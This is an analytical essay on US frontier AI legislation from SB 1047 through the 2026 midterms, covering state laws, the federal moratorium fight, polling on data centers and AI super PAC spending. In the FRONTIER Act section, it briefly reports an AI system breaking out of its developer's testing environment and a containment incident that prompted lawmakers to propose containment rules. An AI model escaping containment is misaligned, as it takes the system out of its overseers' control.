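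In June, the Assembly privacy committee made the bill stricter in some ways by removing an exemption for developers who certified that their own models were harmless and by requiring outside audits. The August amendments mostly made it less strict. The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a critical harm had happened or was imminent, which Brookings considers the most significant change. Legislators also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and kept a smaller board.

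Anthropic had asked for the limit on lawsuits and afterward wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and the governor, when the state had a large budget deficit.

AIPI had asked voters about both changes only two weeks earlier. Voters wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred (69% to 17%) and to keep the Frontier Model Division (56% to 16%). AIPI's questions may have favored the stricter version, but the margins were wide and legislators still made both changes. One company's objections seem to have influenced them more than the poll did, as one would expect on an issue few voters follow.

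### The veto and the objection about size

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, accepted that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill sorted AI models by cost and computing power rather than by how people used them. He argued that it would give the public a "false sense of security" by missing smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

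The point about small models is fair. The bill would not have covered a specialized biology model that cost $5 million to train, however dangerous it was. Starting in 2027, regulators could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that also covered some models trained with less computing power but which developers could reasonably expect to perform as well. Still, the gap is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left both large and small ones without these rules.

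The complaint about basic functions is weaker. Size determined which developers the bill covered, but their duties depended on the risk of critical harm. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. The model's developer would have had to test it, but the same model might also help someone make a pathogen, and nobody knows all the uses people will find for a model when it is trained. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described the choice as either making developers build such systems safely or trying to restrict the systems afterward.

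Newsom signed a successor law, SB 53, a year later (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It uses the same computing threshold, which also suggests that size wasn't his only objection to SB 1047. He may have objected more to the bill's duties and liability, or to the opposition it had provoked. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

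### The bills Newsom signed instead

In the veto message, Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the total as 17 but lists 18:

| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images | AB 1831, SB 1381, SB 926, SB 981 | Extend child pornography laws to AI images, make some sexual deepfakes a crime, and require platforms to let people report them |
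| Elections | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require labels on AI-generated political ads and restrict deceptive election content |
| Performers | AB 2602, AB 1836 | Limit digital replicas of living and dead people |
| Transparency | AB 2013, SB 942 | Make developers disclose training data and help people identify AI-generated content |
| Health care | AB 3030, SB 1120 | Require disclosure of AI-written messages to patients and restrict AI in insurers' decisions about care |
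| Schools | AB 2876, SB 1288 | Add AI literacy to curriculum planning and study the use of AI in education |
| Privacy and definitions | AB 1008, AB 2885 | Apply privacy law to data in AI systems and define AI in state law |
| State government | SB 896 | Require disclosure when the state uses AI to communicate, and a study of threats to infrastructure |

Only SB 896 comes close to addressing catastrophic risk. It assigns a state agency to study threats that could cause mass casualties, but it puts no safety duties on developers.

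Legislators passed SB 1047 as well as these bills, so attention to everyday harms didn't stop it in the legislature. But the everyday bills may have made it easier for Newsom to veto SB 1047. He had signed so many AI bills that he could veto one without looking indifferent to the subject, and he emphasized them in his veto message. He might have vetoed SB 1047 anyway. The everyday bills also had different opponents. AB 2602 passed the Senate by 37 to 1, and it would have cost the largest AI companies much less than a law making them liable for disasters.

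### Public pressure or elite persuasion

Supporters saw the bill as an expression of popular feeling. In a column on the veto, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that people increasingly feared and resented AI, and that state legislators were reflecting their constituents' wishes or even moderating them. The sponsors blamed the veto on the power of a rich industry. The polls show that legislators voted as most of their constituents would have wanted, but not that resentment of AI produced the constituents' views or the legislators' votes.

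Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* gives an opponent's account. It argues that a safety movement with billionaire backers persuaded lawmakers before most academics and companies were paying attention, and that support weakened once they objected. The 32–1 vote in May, before most of the lobbying and before any poll results, fits this account well, as does the rise in opposition from one senator to nine. But the account doesn't explain why unions and women's groups later joined the bill's supporters, or why most voters liked the bill even after hearing the case against it. The backlash Reason describes came from researchers, businesses and politicians, not from the wider public.

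Neither side found many voters for whom SB 1047 was decisive. In AIPI's July poll, 47% said a representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, while 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person and 16% less likely. The Latino Community Foundation (2024) found that 8 in 10 Latino voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported regulating AI. But people can easily say that about any cause they approve of, and the same voters named the cost of living, housing and jobs as the top issues. AIPI acknowledged in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* that AI was less salient than other political issues.

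The sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September and 7,000 signatures on a petition. California has over 22 million registered voters, so fewer than one in 5,000 called. Newsom was also in his last term as governor, so voters couldn't vote him out over a veto, though he might lose allies in the unions and Hollywood.

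## AI laws after SB 1047: the coalitions behind them

Eight months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the US House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban would have covered laws on deepfakes and children's safety as well as any new frontier law, so people with very different complaints about AI had the same reason to fight it, and they defeated it. When states later passed frontier laws, the most visible supporters were a narrower group that included some of the companies those laws regulate.

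### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

The House passed the ban on May 22, 2025, as part of President Trump's budget bill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) estimated that it would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American companies to compete with China.

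Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), a children's advocacy group had already led 77 organizations in asking congressional leaders to drop it. These groups could oppose the ban without agreeing on what AI laws should require, because each had some state law it wanted to keep or pass.

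AI safety advocates also opposed the ban, and they emphasized everyday harms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, noted that the ban would block frontier bills such as SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. But its paper focused on five broader areas at risk, including consumer protection, children's online safety and the government's own use of AI. Biometric Update reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose how they test them.

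### What the poll about children measured

A week after the House vote, Common Sense Media and the polling firm Echelon Insights published a survey of 1,022 voters, 59% of whom opposed putting the ban in the budget bill. Republican voters opposed it by 50% to 31%, although their own party had written it.

Questions that gave voters a reason to object produced larger majorities. Seventy percent said Congress shouldn't block state rules on AI and technology because doing so could roll back protections for children online. Eighty-one percent agreed with a statement that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines" for a decade. The 59% figure is a better guide to opinion on the ban itself because that question included less of the opponents' argument.

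Child safety was the poll's strongest theme. Ninety-three percent of voters were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI-generated content. Eighty-six percent preferred an approach that protected children from dangers online, while 7% preferred one that avoided regulation for the sake of growth and innovation. None of the published findings concern biological weapons or loss of control. Opponents of the ban could use the poll as evidence that children's safety was a popular argument, but the findings don't show whether voters wanted states to regulate frontier AI.

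### What moved the Senate

Senators voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ban. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, because Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, also voted for removal after his attempt at a compromise failed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them voting with all the Democrats would have been enough to remove it. The best evidence about motives is therefore what the few Republicans who opposed the ban said before its defeat was certain.

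The Markup (2025) reports that these Republicans warned of deepfakes, threats to jobs and interference with states' rights. Axios (2025) adds a reason that had little to do with AI. The Senate's version of the ban put popular internet grants at risk by making states choose between enforcing their AI laws and receiving certain federal money for broadband. A senator from a rural state could have voted against it to protect that money, even if no voters there had complained about chatbots.

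Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, mattered most. She argued that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy, according to Inside Privacy. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) notes that Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* quotes another argument from the debate, about protecting entertainers' names, images and likenesses. This is a serious business matter in Tennessee because Nashville is the center of country music.

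Organized labor's role is less clear in accounts of the July vote. Newser reports that Cruz blamed the defeat partly on a teachers' union leader, but he also blamed China, Newsom and "transgender groups", so his list is poor evidence of who had influence.

Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and let states keep regulating child sexual abuse content, children's online safety and deceptive practices, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The deal would have let states address many everyday complaints about AI, but none of its exemptions covered frontier laws, which would have stayed blocked for five years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the compromise did "nothing to protect kids or consumers", as IAPP reports. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole ban.

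State frontier laws thus survived in part because of a dispute over how well the exemptions protected children. Everyday distrust of AI helped preserve these laws, whether or not anyone in the dispute had them in mind. But opponents of the ban did not necessarily value them. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who had defended state laws, later drafted a federal AI framework that would require large developers to manage catastrophic risk but would also preempt state laws on the same subject, according to a summary by her office.

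### The defense bill and the executive order

In late 2025, Republicans tried again to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill. Trump had an executive order ready, but Republicans in Congress asked for time to find a bill to attach the ban to. They then dropped it from the defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Its president, Brad Carson, said that Americans wanted safeguards to protect children. The group had been part of the campaign and had reason to describe it as large, but its list places unions and parents on the same side as an AI safety group.

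Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, writes in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that after that defeat, the White House ordered the Justice Department to go after states with their own AI laws. She argues that if the ban had succeeded, it would have "erased" California's and New York's frontier laws before they took effect.

That is probably right about the House's version. Under the Senate's version, a state could have kept its laws by giving up federal money, though accounts differ on how much. Cantwell said the ban held $42 billion in broadband funding hostage, while the Daily Caller News Foundation says the compromise applied the condition to half a billion dollars for AI infrastructure. California could have afforded to lose its share of the smaller sum. The ban would still have given Newsom, who had already vetoed one frontier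 bill, a convenient reason to veto the next.

### How three states passed frontier laws

California acted first. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI, and Senator Scott Wiener used their report in writing SB 53. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, backed the new bill, as did the Secure AI Project, a policy group concerned with catastrophic risk. Anthropic also endorsed it, according to FeedBagel's *Illinois advances frontier AI safety bill to House*. SB 53 lacks the broad liability that had united much of the industry against SB 1047.

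New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors included Assembly member Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

Accounts differ on whether New York requires an audit. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists mandatory audits among the features that set Illinois apart from both other states.

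The Illinois law, SB 315, is the best documented of the three. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Incident reporting begins in 2027, and safety frameworks and annual audits follow in 2028.

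Those audits check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully, pass its audit and still release something risky. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told Capitol News Illinois that many of the requirements were modest relative to the scale of the technology.

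### Public anger or bargaining

OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill. Schweikert (2026) writes in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that legislators were trying to create a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Companies had an interest in this because three similar state laws are cheaper to follow than three different ones. The main objection came from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, which said private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

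Politicians appealed to public distrust. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, said that for too long the public "had to simply trust" AI developers, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Pritzker accused a handful of companies of trying to push costs onto ordinary people. But Dougherty names no union, parents' group or opponent of data centers among the bill's backers. Daniel Didech, its House sponsor, pointed to harm that had already happened, including what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. Those are early examples of the dangers that frontier laws address, so they could raise support even without distrust of everyday AI.

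Bargaining among experts, companies and legislators therefore explains the content of the three laws better than public anger does. Anger could still explain why the companies negotiated. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 315 two years later, perhaps because it expected voters to get a stricter law otherwise. A simpler explanation is that SB 315 required much less than SB 1047.

Massachusetts helps compare these explanations because a much more demanding proposal came up there the same month Pritzker signed the Illinois law. If fear of the public had made OpenAI accept frontier regulation in general, it should have been willing to accept this proposal too.

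### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent reviews of the leading developers' models at least once every 120 days. Outside evaluators would judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, without relying on the developer's own guidelines. The results would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

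Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI opposed it and asked the state to follow the Illinois law instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared Illinois' audits to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also said the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers feared.

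Anthropic also paid for a poll, which the MassINC Polling Group released in the week of the Senate debate. GBH reports that 75% of Massachusetts voters supported the proposed regulation and at least 65% were concerned about AI's potential dangers. At least 82% said that AI without safeguards could create serious risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Support for nine specific measures averaged only 56%, so some voters who liked the general idea were less sure about its parts.

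Two people who commented on the poll for GBH linked the results to everyday experience. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, who campaigns for frontier laws, made the argument for spillover when he said that people were still dealing with the effects of the last wave of technology, felt a little powerless and wanted their representatives to act. John Basl, a philosopher at Northeastern University, thought the poll probably understated people's worries because it focused on "big one-shot risks" and missed the ways doctors and lawyers already use AI. The published results don't show whether voters with these everyday worries were more likely to support the proposal.

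The votes in the Massachusetts legislature are weak evidence of support for frontier AI rules, because the Senate attached the rules to a $575 million economic development bill. A senator could have voted for the package because of a project back home. The House had passed its version 148 to 2 without any AI rules, and Governor Maura Healey hadn't included them in her original proposal. Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a joint version in early December. The bill will die if they don't finish by January 5, 2027.

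### The federal FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal also began as a bargain. In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that it combined duties on frontier AI with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

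The sponsors narrowed the preemption and, on July 23, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and pay for annual audits. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also face assessments by government-licensed organizations.

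The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. None of the three state laws grants this power. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day.

In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers over catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That would probably have ruled out the Massachusetts proposal, which the state's Senate passed the next day. The 2025 ban had threatened child safety groups, performers and consumer advocates as well as AI safety groups, but the July bill aimed its preemption at frontier laws, so a parents' group could ignore it and keep its own protections.

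The bill's sponsors mostly talked about dangers from frontier AI itself. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, another sponsor wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in mid-September, with Trump still opposed to regulation.

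Neither chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. Trahan had revised it after the midterms gave Democrats control of the next Congress, and the new version no longer preempts stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined it. Two competing proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would also leave stronger state laws in force. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which goes further than anything the states have passed.

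| Law or bill | Outside check on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No required audit | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | One audit or none, depending on the account | Signed in December 2025 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audit of compliance | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 |
| Massachusetts proposal | Review of models' dangers at least every 120 days, plus an annual compliance review | Passed by the Senate, in talks with the House |
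| FRONTIER Act, July version | Annual audits, and licensed assessors for the largest developers | In House committees, with a revised version from Trahan |

### Blocking a law and passing one

Different groups can oppose the same law for different reasons. In 2025, governors defending states' rights, parents worried about chatbots and researchers worried about bioweapons all opposed a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. To pass a frontier AI law, supporters have to agree on its text, find time for it and keep the support of enough legislators when companies object. Parents who helped stop the federal ban have no particular reason to do that work for a law on testing models.

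The evidence for an alliance between people worried about everyday AI and people worried about catastrophic risks is therefore strong for blocking legislation and much weaker for enacting it. Unions, actors and women's groups endorsed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. The laws that passed afterward were less demanding and had support from at least one frontier developer. Broad coalitions may still have pushed governors to sign something. A frontier law enacted despite the leading developers' joint opposition would be better evidence of public pressure, but no state has enacted one yet.

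### Did chatbot bills crowd out frontier bills?

California's 2025 session allows a direct comparison because legislators passed both SB 53 and SB 243 that September. SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners. It requires their operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it adds protections for minors, including reminders to take breaks. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 and SB 243 two weeks later. He also signed measures on deepfake pornography, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

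The frontier bill, SB 53, and the chatbot bill passed in the same session, so neither took votes the other needed. It is harder to rule out that work on chatbots left staff less time to defend a stronger version of SB 53, or that agreeing to one AI bill made the governor feel entitled to demand changes in another, because the final votes wouldn't show either effect. But industry lobbying and the previous year's veto of SB 1047 are enough to explain why SB 53 was weaker.

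On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on chatbots for children that Common Sense Media had sponsored. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom objected that it might lead to a complete ban on such products for minors.

| | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | SB 53 (2025) | SB 1047 (2024) |
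| Companion chatbots | SB 243 (2025) | AB 1064 (2025) |

Newsom signed the milder bill on each subject and vetoed the stricter one. His decisions seem to have depended more on how much a bill demanded of companies than on whether it addressed an everyday harm or a catastrophic one, though four bills are too few to prove much.

In two other states, frontier rules moved ahead of everyday ones. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the frontier bill in an eight-bill package, while bills on the use of chatbots in mental health care and of AI in schools were still under consideration, according to SCETV. If everyday concerns crowded out frontier ones, the popular bills about patients and children would have moved first and left no room for an abstract one about catastrophe. The support of OpenAI and Anthropic may have made SB 315 easier to pass.

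In Massachusetts, Senator Michael Moore proposed amending the economic development bill that carried the frontier rules to add a data center moratorium and a measure on data centers' energy costs. The Massachusetts Legislature's (2026) list of amendments records both as withdrawn. There is no evidence that the frontier rules displaced them. But the Senate's bill included those rules despite local anger about data centers, and the people who were angry got neither of Moore's measures.

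## The 2026 midterms and the votes on data centers

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws with little sign that voters were paying attention. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, are a better test of how much AI mattered to voters, because it was a prominent issue and they could act on it. Two polls seem to conflict on whether they did. In NBC News' exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centers had played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, only 1% said AI drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

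### Rating one issue and choosing among many

NBC's respondents rated each issue separately, so they could call any number of them crucial or major. Ninety percent gave one of those ratings to government corruption, 89% to the cost of living, 74% to the war in Iran, 73% to immigration enforcement and 56% to AI. These shares add up to 382%, so the average respondent rated nearly four of the five issues that highly.

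Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, called AI "the bottom option", which suggests that respondents picked from a list. If AI were every voter's third concern, all of them could call it a major factor on a question like NBC's and none could choose it on Cygnal's. The subjects also differed, since NBC combined AI with data centers while Buchanan spoke of AI alone. A voter angry about electricity prices might have called data centers a major factor for NBC and chosen the cost of living for Cygnal.

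Other choose-one questions gave results close to Cygnal's. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. Even NBC got a low number when it asked this way in its October poll, with 3% saying AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

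The polling firm TrueDot tested the effect of wording in a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters, which Lundry describes. It asked a random half how much their vote depended on where candidates stood on data centers, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked the follow-up question only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

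OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to want a low number, but that can't easily explain a 24-point gap between two random halves of one sample. Many people seem to say an issue had some influence on their vote if the question assumes that it did. The 33% is probably closer to the truth than the 57%, though people are not always good judges of what influenced them. Only 3% of the whole sample named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, which placed data centers 14th out of 15 issues.

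### The top issues in the AP Voter Poll

In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll: The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues*, 2026). That leaves about 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined, including AI, immigration and the war in Iran.

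When the AP asked about data centers separately, about 1 in 4 voters called them crucial to their vote, close to the 23% in NBC's exit poll. The match is not independent confirmation, because the AP and the main television networks, including NBC and CBS, had agreed to share a single election survey in 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *2026 United States elections*. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), with about 79,500 respondents, appears to draw on the same interviews. The networks' figures on AI are therefore best treated as one poll.

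### What the local measures did

Voters were much less ambivalent when they could decide about data centers directly. Opponents won 40 of the 41 local contests that the website Ballotpedia counted. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have allowed or helped construction. Lundry used a broader definition and counted 47 measures in ten states, of which opponents won 46. Opponents received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

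| Type of measure in Lundry's count | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
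| Bond required before a data center can get a tax break | 1 | 87% |

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings, so their opposition went beyond that one project.

Data center opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule didn't mention data centers. Other procedural rules passed narrowly. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% voted to require a public vote on big developments. Frontier AI regulation also consists largely of procedures, such as safety frameworks and audits, and people who will vote to keep a building out of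 their town may not feel strongly about the procedure for approving it. But five small contests are weak evidence, and rural voters can have their own reasons to dislike zoning.

The landslides also overstate national feeling, since local people had already organized against a project in many of these places, which is how the measures reached the ballot. The 47 contests together drew fewer than 3% as many votes as the Texas Senate race. Still, polls show widespread opposition. In the CBS version of the exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans.

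### Why voters said no

Voters opposed data centers mainly because of money. When TrueDot asked voters nationally what worried them about data centers, 23% named higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the power grid, 15% harms from AI and 13% water use. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill. Lundry argues that data centers were the one visible part of the rise in living costs. Residents can also vote down a data center, which they can't do with grocery prices.

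Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Land and jobs were also concerns. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance or help technology companies collect more personal data. Hearing that data centers run services such as Netflix did little to persuade some participants, because those services already worked fine.

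Some of the anger was directed at politicians. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that feeling ignored by politicians had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves. Voters in Wilmington and in Ashville, Ohio, overruled their local governments.

Cygnal's *How Socialism & Negative Emotions Are Driving the Election and Trump Defection* reports that in September, 85% favored laws making AI data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and grid upgrades they need, instead of relying on companies' voluntary commitments. Such a law would address the most common complaint but would not regulate frontier models. However, people who doubt a company's promise about their power bill might also doubt its promise to test its models.

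### Looking for a link to catastrophic risk

There is almost no evidence that fear of catastrophe drove these votes. The closest is the 15% in TrueDot's survey who named harms from AI, but they could have meant job losses, deepfakes or chatbots. The survey also has no separate results for the towns that voted.

A New Jersey poll by Stockton University gives a reason to doubt the link. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous wherever its data center is, whereas noise, water use and the loss of farmland are local. If catastrophic risk were voters' main worry, their opposition should have depended much less on where the data centers were.

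People can also oppose a nearby data center and still want AI development to continue. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 40% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data center within ten miles of home and 29% supported one. Only 27% of them favored a pause in developing advanced AI, while nearly 55% wanted companies to continue while Congress worked on regulations. At least 13% therefore opposed a local data center without favoring a pause.

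Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, saw a looser connection. He thought general anxiety about AI had affected how people saw data centers, and that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had fed that anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard something similar from voters, who felt the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. This is consistent with people having one overall feeling about AI, but that feeling could still lead them to want only a ban on data centers.

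When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Buchanan doesn't explain what a crackdown would involve. Health insurers are unpopular because of costs and denied claims, and voters may have had similar everyday complaints about AI companies in mind.

### What the candidates' ads were about

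Data centers featured heavily in some of the biggest races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's ads called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". A memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown won by about five points. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated a candidate she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

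These wins don't show that the ads worked. *Reason* reports that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Operatives in both parties had also told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. *Reason* attributes this to candidates of both parties having turned against data centers, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. Democrats may also have used the message more in difficult races, in which case the comparison would be weak evidence of the ads' effect.

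Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, is the clearest case of a candidate linking everyday worries to rules for frontier AI. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that El-Sayed called AI the most important issue and tied it to jobs and affordability. He also wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. His victory shows that a candidate can combine these positions and win in a good year for Democrats, but it doesn't show which of them attracted votes.

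### The super PACs

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6. Groups favoring fewer rules spent $27.9 million, and groups favoring more spent $44.4 million.

| Network | Who is behind it | Method | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman with Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Backed candidates in both parties | Lost all three competitive races it chose, but won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
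| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm), with donations to its PACs from Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Backed candidates in both parties | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and unions of teachers and professors | Attacked candidates over AI | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, formerly of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Attacked Republicans over AI | All six targets lost |

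Leading the Future wants a single federal law that preempts state rules. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing and finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. Its most expensive defeat may have been in South Carolina, where it spent at least $3.2 million supporting Andrews' opponent, Darline Graham. These results cover only the general election and exclude Alex Bores's earlier defeat.

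The winning candidates backed by Public First included two legislators known for AI bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won California's 11th district. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, won Colorado's 8th. Wiener's victory gives Congress a member with unusual experience of frontier AI regulation, but it is weak evidence that voters wanted such regulation, because his San Francisco district would have elected a Democrat in any year.

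Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together report 11 wins in 11 attempts between them, but both counted Husted, so they had ten different targets. Nine were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A swing toward Democrats can't explain his defeat, though local issues may have decided the race.

### Catastrophe was missing from the safety ads

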